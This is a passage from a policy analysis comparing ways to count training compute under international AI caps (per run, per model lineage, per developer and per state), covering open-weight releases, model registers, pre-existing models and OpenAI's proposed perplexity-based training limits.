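- **Cheap changes.** Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, write from experience in corporate compliance that some modifications greatly change a model's risks with little compute. The Commission can still treat these as significant, because the one-third figure is only an indicator, but companies can't easily predict when it will.
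- **Repeated changes.** Orrick points out that the guidelines don't specify whether one company's successive modifications add up, and advises companies to keep a running total.
- **New models.** *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) still describes it as uncertain how much change turns a general-purpose model into a new one.

A modified model can also cross the systemic-risk threshold without the modifier becoming a provider under the one-third test. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ is above the threshold of 10²⁵, but the addition is only 31% of the original, so the modifier isn't a provider. If anyone has to notify the Commission, it is presumably the original developer, which may not know about the extra training.

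### Would a minimum share work under a cap?

The one-third test would work badly as a counting rule for a cap, because every modifier would stop just below the threshold. Suppose a modifier counted only its own compute if it added less than a third of the inherited total, and counted the inherited total as well if it added more. With the example's model, adding 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP would give a count of 2.6 × 10²³, while adding 2.7 × 10²³ would give 1.07 × 10²⁴, which is illegal.

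If eight successive modifiers each added just under a third to the running total of compute, they could multiply it nearly tenfold, since (4/3)⁸ ≈ 10, and none of them would inherit anything.

Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% rule for fine-tuning is stricter than the one-third test. In the example, it would ignore additions of up to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the software company's and the bank's training would both count, and the bank would break the cap as it does under plain transfer. But unless the rule added up small modifications across companies, a longer chain could grow as it could under the one-third test.

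California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a fixed compute threshold for treating a fine-tuned model as new. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning with less compute would have produced a derivative of the original model. The threshold is 30% of the compute used to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, but 3% for one trained with 10²⁷.

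A fixed minimum suits a cap better than a share, because a share allows the largest uncounted additions to the largest models. If the rule exempted additions of up to 10²¹ FLOP, it would take 200 successive modifiers to bring the example's model from 8 × 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP. If it exempted additions of up to 10²² FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft agreement starts to require declarations, it would take only 20. Anyone who added more than the minimum would inherit the full total. This would spare most hobbyists the paperwork without letting larger modifiers restart the count at zero.

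### What release does to each unit

Under a cap on each training run, the count starts from zero with every run, whoever made the weights. Publishing the weights therefore gives the developer no extra allowance, and all three modifiers in the example comply. MIRI's lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training runs could stop all three, but only because they start from an existing model, whether or not that model is public.

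Release affects a lineage cap the most, because the total differs so much depending on whether the compute count transfers with the weights or resets. Before release, one developer keeps all the records. Afterwards, the lineage can split into thousands of branches, each with its own modifier and total, and nobody sees all of them. The original developer can't supply records of training it didn't do, so each modifier has to add records of its own.

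If the unit is the developer, publishing the weights doesn't change anyone's account. The original developer's 8 × 10²³ FLOP stays in its account for the period when it used the compute, and each modifier records only its own 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. This amounts to freeze and reset. Transfer would make little sense here, because if a thousand companies downloaded and modified the model, their accounts would together gain 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for training that happened once.

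Release could also reduce a developer's research allowance under a share cap. When customers run a published model on their own chips, the developer needs fewer chips to serve them, and its total falls if idle chips don't count towards it. That would give the developer a small reason to keep the weights private.

Under an annual limit on states, weights can cross a border without changing any state's compute count. If the developer and the three modifiers are in four different countries, the developer's state records 8 × 10²³ FLOP and the others record 1.5 × 10²³ each. No state records the full 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to produce the final model. A country with a small limit could import the strongest published models and use its whole allowance to improve them.

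### What would a register of released models contain?

Transfer works only if an inspector can connect a set of weights to a compute total. At release, the developer could register:

- a hash of the weights, which identifies that exact version
- the total training compute, the method of estimation and the figures behind it
- a list of all the model's ancestors and the compute used for each.

Anyone who modified a model would register the hash of the weights they started from, the compute they added and the hash of the result. The register could then calculate the new total, so they wouldn't have to investigate the model's history. If the original figure turned out to be wrong, the regulator could apply the correction to future training without penalising people who had relied on the old figure.

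A hash identifies only exact copies. People often convert weights to a less precise number format so that a model fits on a smaller computer. This involves no further training but changes the hash completely. The register would need entries for common conversions, and inspectors would need weight-comparison tests to identify other altered copies.

The register can't rely on voluntary entries, since most models on Hugging Face list no parent. A model's size alone isn't enough to work out a missing total either. The European Commission's guidelines estimate the training compute of eight unnamed models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates range from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the largest model has the lowest. It was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, while the smallest was trained on 36 trillion. Releasers would therefore have to declare the number of training tokens or the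 chip-hours as well.

### Models released before the cap

Many powerful models would already be public when any cap took effect. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, were trained with about four and five times the draft treaties' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, respectively. Companies also build products on published models, as Gnani.AI did with Evon.

Under strict transfer, any further training of R1 would be illegal from the first day of the cap, even training to adapt it for a hospital or remove a dangerous ability. Under reset, a modifier could add up to 10²⁴ FLOP to gpt-oss-120B, bringing its total to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

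The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current models. Inspectors would start by checking whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. If anyone created a model that was dangerous just to run, governments would also have to control the use of models, which would be more invasive. The agreement's limit of 10²³ FLOP for each post-training run is 2% of gpt-oss-120B's total training compute, but successive runs could add up to much more.

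Read literally, Miotti and Wasil's ban on possessing systems above 10²⁴ FLOP would make every downloaded copy of R1 illegal. Governments could order cloud companies to stop offering the model, but they couldn't find every private copy.

The EU gave providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 extra time, until 2 August 2027, to comply with the AI Act. That deadline still applied in July 2026, when Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reviewed a package of amendments to the Act. The Commission doesn't require these providers to retrain a model to make up for past actions that they can't undo, or when information about its training data is missing, but they must disclose and justify such gaps.

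Endal and colleagues find it unclear how the 2027 deadline affects a company that substantially modifies an older model before then. The company may have duties of its own while the original provider still has time to comply. A compute cap would have a similar problem if modifiers had to report totals before the original developers had declared theirs.

One solution is to give older models a small separate allowance. The regulator would record each model's total on the starting date and cap later additions, for example at 10²³ FLOP for the whole chain of modifiers. A version of gpt-oss-120B could then reach at most about 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, however many companies worked on it in turn. People could still adapt and repair old models, but couldn't use them as a starting point for unlimited training.

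If negotiators announced the starting date in advance, developers would have a reason to train and publish larger models before then. Negotiators could avoid this by choosing a date already in the past, as Dalrymple did in 2023 with a cut-off of September 2021.

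## How do the four units compare on the same activity?

Take two developers in the same country over one year. In units of 10²³ FLOP, the first developer uses:

- 6 on experiments
- 2 on a training run that fails
- 7 on pre-training a base model
- 4 on continuing that model from its last checkpoint
- 1 on post-training, which turns it into the developer's main model
- 0.5 on generating practice data with the main model
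- 2 on training a small student model from scratch on that data.

The second developer uses 15 on work of its own. Neither builds on anyone else's models.

### Six counts from one year

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is 10 in these units, and it gives different verdicts on the same work:

| Unit | Sum | Count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run (the largest) | 7 | 7 | Legal |
| Lineage of the main model | 7 + 4 + 1 | 12 | Illegal |
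| Lineage of the student, by weights only | 2 | 2 | Legal |
| Lineage of the student, by full causal history | 12 + 0.5 + 2 | 14.5 | Illegal |
| Developer | 6 + 2 + 7 + 4 + 1 + 0.5 + 2 | 22.5 | Illegal |
| State's year | 22.5 + 15 | 37.5 | Illegal |

The student has the widest range of counts. Its count would be 2.5 under the European Commission's rules if the practice data stayed private. It could reach 20.5 under Aguirre's definition if software, rather than an engineer, had used the experiments to choose the main model's settings. By full causal history, the student also has a higher count than the main model that taught it, although the student is smaller and probably less capable.

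The caps would also stop the work at different points. If the developer worked in the order listed, a lineage cap would halt it three-quarters of the way through the continuation. A developer cap would halt it less than a third of the way through training the base model, because the experiments and the failed run had already used 8 of the 10.

Some verdicts change the following year. Suppose the developer trains the main model for another 5 and does nothing else. The largest run and the developer's total for the year are then both 5, which is legal, but the main model's lineage has grown to 17.

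### Equally strict limits

The lowest cap that would allow the first year's work is 7 × 10²³ FLOP for a run, 1.2 × 10²⁴ for a lineage traced through weights, 2.25 × 10²⁴ for a developer and 3.75 × 10²⁴ for the state.

These limits are equally strict only for this pattern of work. A developer that ran no experiments could put its whole allowance of 2.25 × 10²⁴ into one run, more than three times the largest run in the example. If the state gave its entire allowance to one developer, that run could be more than five times as large.

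A regulator mainly worried about a single powerful model would choose different limits. To ensure that no model received more than 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, it would have to set the developer's and the state's limits at that amount, which is about half of what the first developer used and a third of what the state used. No limit on individual runs could guarantee this, because a model can be trained over several successive runs.

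There is no standard conversion rate between the units either. In projects with published figures, final training runs made up about 10% to 50% of development compute, so a developer's limit might need to be two to ten times the limit for a model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that GPT-3 took 46% of the compute used for all notable models released in 2020, while Google's Minerva, the largest model of 2022, took 15% of that year's. The total for all models was therefore about twice the largest model's compute in 2020 and nearly seven times in 2022. These figures are worldwide and exclude experiments, so a single country's ratio could be quite different.

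### The units against the three tests

| Unit | Resistance to evasion | Data an inspector needs | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Weak, because every further run, parallel model and teacher gets a full allowance of its own. | The least, because chip logs and a utilisation figure for one run are enough. | Release makes no difference, because each run starts at zero whoever made the weights. |
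| Lineage | Strong for inherited weights but weak for teachers, because a student's weights don't reveal who taught it. | The most detailed, because the inspector needs records of every earlier stage, some of them from other companies. | Release matters most here, because the count depends on whether it transfers and on an honest published total. |
| Developer | Good against dividing work among runs and models, but training from earlier years or other companies goes uncounted. | Broad, because the inspector needs logs for all the company's chips as well as its ownership records and contracts. | A newcomer can build on a strong published model without using any of its own allowance for the earlier training. |
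| State's year | Good against dividing work among companies, but one model can take the whole total and developers can train abroad. | The broadest, because the inspector needs a register of the country's chips and proof of what each did when not training. | Weights cross borders without an entry, so a state with a small limit can import strong models and improve them. |

### How many things must a regulator track?

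The first developer carries out five training runs besides its experiments. If each experiment used 10²² FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft agreement requires a declaration, there would be 60 more runs. The same year's work produces two finished models, and therefore two lineages, but involves only one developer and one state.

Most worldwide forecasts count models. Kumar and Manning started from about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶ in April 2025. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (10 in its slower scenario and 80 in its faster one) and more than 200 by 2030.

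Those forecasts are now hard to check. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP, plus 22 that might belong on the list. This fits the starting point of the forecasts, but the list only goes up to about mid-2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used for leading language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run by September 2026 should have been more than ten times the size of Grok 3's in February 2025, which Epoch AI estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Yet the largest run it knew of in September 2026 was still Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Either runs have stopped growing or, more probably, developers have stopped publishing enough to estimate them. In either case, a regulator can't rely on public lists.

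The forecasts also understate a regulator's work at the compute level in the draft treaties. In May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them met Epoch AI's criteria for a notable model. Epoch AI also counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is a post-trained version of V3, whereas a regulator of individual training runs would count at least two runs.

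Thresholds that move with the largest run keep the number of models they cover manageable. Kumar and Manning expected a steady 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. That works for a reporting duty, but a cap defined this way would rise with the runs it was supposed to stop. Many developers would probably also respond to a cap by training models just under it. Inspectors might still be able to ignore most small runs, because in 2023 about 90% of the compute for notable models went into those within a factor of ten of the largest.

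Counting developers or states gives far fewer entries. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of leading American companies at five to ten, and only a few countries have very large data centres. But each entry covers much more activity, so the number of entries is a poor guide to how many inspectors are needed.

### Combining ledgers

Suppose a treaty adopts all four of the limits that just allow the example. Removing them one at a time shows what each contributes.

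Without the lineage limit, the developer could train the same model in three successive runs of 7, for a total of 21, and start again the next January. Without the developer limit, it could take over the second developer's share of the state's allowance and use it all on experiments, which the run limit would barely restrict and the lineage limit would not cover. Without the state limit, ten companies could each use 22.5.

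Removing the run limit changes the least. A run's compute is always part of the lineage of the model it produces, so a lineage limit of 12 already prevents any run above 12. A separate run limit restricts training further only if it is below the lineage limit. It is still useful because inspectors can approve or stop a run before anyone has worked out the model's full history. A treaty could get the same benefit from a duty to declare large runs, without capping them separately.

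A treaty that limits only runs and the state's total avoids most of the disputes over ancestry and company boundaries. Under limits of 10 per run and 37.5 for the state, every run in the example is legal and nobody can put the whole national total into one run. But a developer could still put the whole total into one model, using four runs. Lineage and developer limits together work better, because the lineage limit carries training over from year to year and the developer limit counts the 8 units of experiments and failed training that aren't part of any finished model's lineage. They still don't limit the number of developers.

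Each additional ledger gives inspectors access to something companies or governments want to keep secret. For a lineage ledger, inspectors need access to the data, training methods and checkpoints, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A leaked checkpoint would also spread the kind of model the cap is meant to restrict. Hashes and an isolated checking cluster, as in Shavit's scheme, would reduce this exposure, but inspectors would still have to see some of the training.

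A developer's ledger reveals its research plans, including ideas that failed, because the inspector needs to know what each job was for. The developer's contracts reveal who its partners are and what they charge. For a state, the sensitive facts are how many chips it has and where they are, and some of those chips may belong to its armed forces or intelligence services. Proving that the other chips were being used to answer users may also expose those users' conversations.

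Using all four units takes less extra work than four separate inspections would, since all the ledgers draw on the same chip logs. Combining them also makes errors easier to find. If the two developers declare training stages that add up to 37.5 but the state's chip logs allow for up to 45, someone has to explain the difference of 7.5, which is more than the compute used to train the whole base model. Inspectors would have to compare the logs with individual stages, because lineage totals count shared ancestors more than once.

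### Does training compute still measure capability?

All four units count training compute, so an objection to that measure applies to all of them. Better algorithms achieve more with each operation, and a model can do more if it computes for longer while answering. Either way, a developer can stay under a cap while its models become more capable.

Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that no government had justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold. Small models had begun to beat much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed Falcon 180B. Hooker attributed such results to cleaner data and better training methods.

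These comparisons use parameter counts, but a small model can take a lot of compute to train if its developer uses enough text. Epoch AI's figure for the smallest Llama-3 is 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is close to the draft treaties' cap. The gap between compute and performance was therefore smaller than the gap between size and performance.

In January 2025, Caputo added in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new laws were relying on pre-training just as companies turned to models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's models from that period show this shift. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure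 of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that pre-training barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

This is a strong argument against counting only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler proposed, but a weaker one against capping all training compute, because reinforcement learning is also training. All four units would count reinforcement learning, provided the rule includes the operations that generate the model's practice answers.

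Pre-training is still producing gains. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that since about February 2026 the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI's figures don't show how much of this came from larger runs and how much from better methods. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, speaking personally, thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the wider acceleration in AI research. If so, a fixed cap on compute will weaken faster than the threefold yearly rate MIRI used.

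Compute spent while using a model has also become more powerful. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models by whether they keep improving when they spend more compute on a task than they did on any one task in training. Suppose a model's practice answers were never longer than 100,000 tokens. An early reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 would gain nothing from going beyond that length, but some newer ones keep improving at a million tokens or more. Tillman thinks companies began to master this only within the previous year, and perhaps only in some fields. As a result, a model's total training compute does less to limit what it can do for someone with many chips. Dangerous abilities also become harder to test for, because an inspector with a modest budget may never see them.

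One reply from supporters of caps is to lower the cap as methods improve. At MIRI's threefold rate, a cap of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ within a year to stay equally strict. This works only if the regulator can estimate the rate and governments are willing to keep tightening the cap.

Another reply is that long answers need chips every time, while training happens once. If a model is dangerous only when it uses a thousand times the normal compute, fewer actors have enough hardware to make it dangerous, and a state's chip register would show who they are. But Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, so this protection may not last long.

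The choice of unit also affects how much a cap slows the algorithmic progress that would weaken it. Caps on a developer or a state restrict the experiments that lead to new methods, while caps on a run or a lineage leave most of that research unrestricted. The difference is limited, since many of the innovations Barnett studied took very little compute.

Hooker proposed replacing fixed thresholds with ones that adjust to the models released each year, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. Under a cap, a limit that adjusts to new models has the same flaw as one tied to the largest run. The second proposal is closer to what OpenAI proposed two years later.

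### Limits based on prediction error

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies compare their models by how well they predict text. The measure is:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to each actual next token in a text it had not seen in training. Log-perplexity is the same as the pre-training loss, and lower is better. OpenAI measured it on code from its own codebase.

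Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. With natural logarithms, that means the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about one half. Companies would agree on a limit and not cross it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

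Such a limit has an advantage over a compute cap because it applies to the model itself, so nobody has to decide where a run began, which ancestors to include or whose chips did the work. Earlier training, discarded experiments and better algorithms all count to the extent that they improve the model's predictions. In the example, inspectors would test the base model after its continuation and get the same result whether the developer had used one run or two.

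The measurement has to be precise. OpenAI's log-perplexity has recently been falling by about 0.156 a year, so its models would pass through the window from 0.7 to 0.68 in under seven weeks. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, that would have taken eleven months.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model splits a text into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another's splits it into 1,600 with an average of 0.65. Both have a total loss of 1,040 and predict the text equally well, but only the second has crossed a limit set at an average loss of 0.68. Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this, and OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments weren't hard.

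*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), by three members of the AI Futures Project, examines a simple version of the proposal, in which companies stop training models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. The first of its three main criticisms is that companies could worsen a model's perplexity without making the model much less useful. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that, but to catch subtler cases they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. It might also be unclear whether a change, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, was an evasion or ordinary research.

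Their second criticism, which Lifland also made of delaying large training runs, is that better methods would accumulate unused in the meantime. Caps on runs and lineages have the same flaw. Larsen and colleagues note that nearly every way of slowing AI lets something build up unused. This includes their own group's share cap, since companies could later move chips back to research.

The third concerns post-training, which the measure leaves out. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pre-trained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any person. That system could most likely help build smarter ones despite the limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and stressed that loss doesn't depend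 on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic is concerned that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

We can estimate the size of this gap from public models. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, compares 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose base models predicted text equally well, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If this also held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, particularly if a limit made post-training the main way to improve.

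Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do some good if a reasonable third party judged compliance, though less than other ways of slowing AI would. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused algorithms.

A compute ledger could cover some of what a perplexity limit misses. It would include reinforcement learning, and it would help auditors detect a score that a company had made worse on purpose. Auditors could use a run's compute to estimate roughly how well the model should predict text, and look more closely at a model that did much worse. A model that did much better than expected would also deserve attention, because the developer had either found a more efficient method or left some training out of the ledger.
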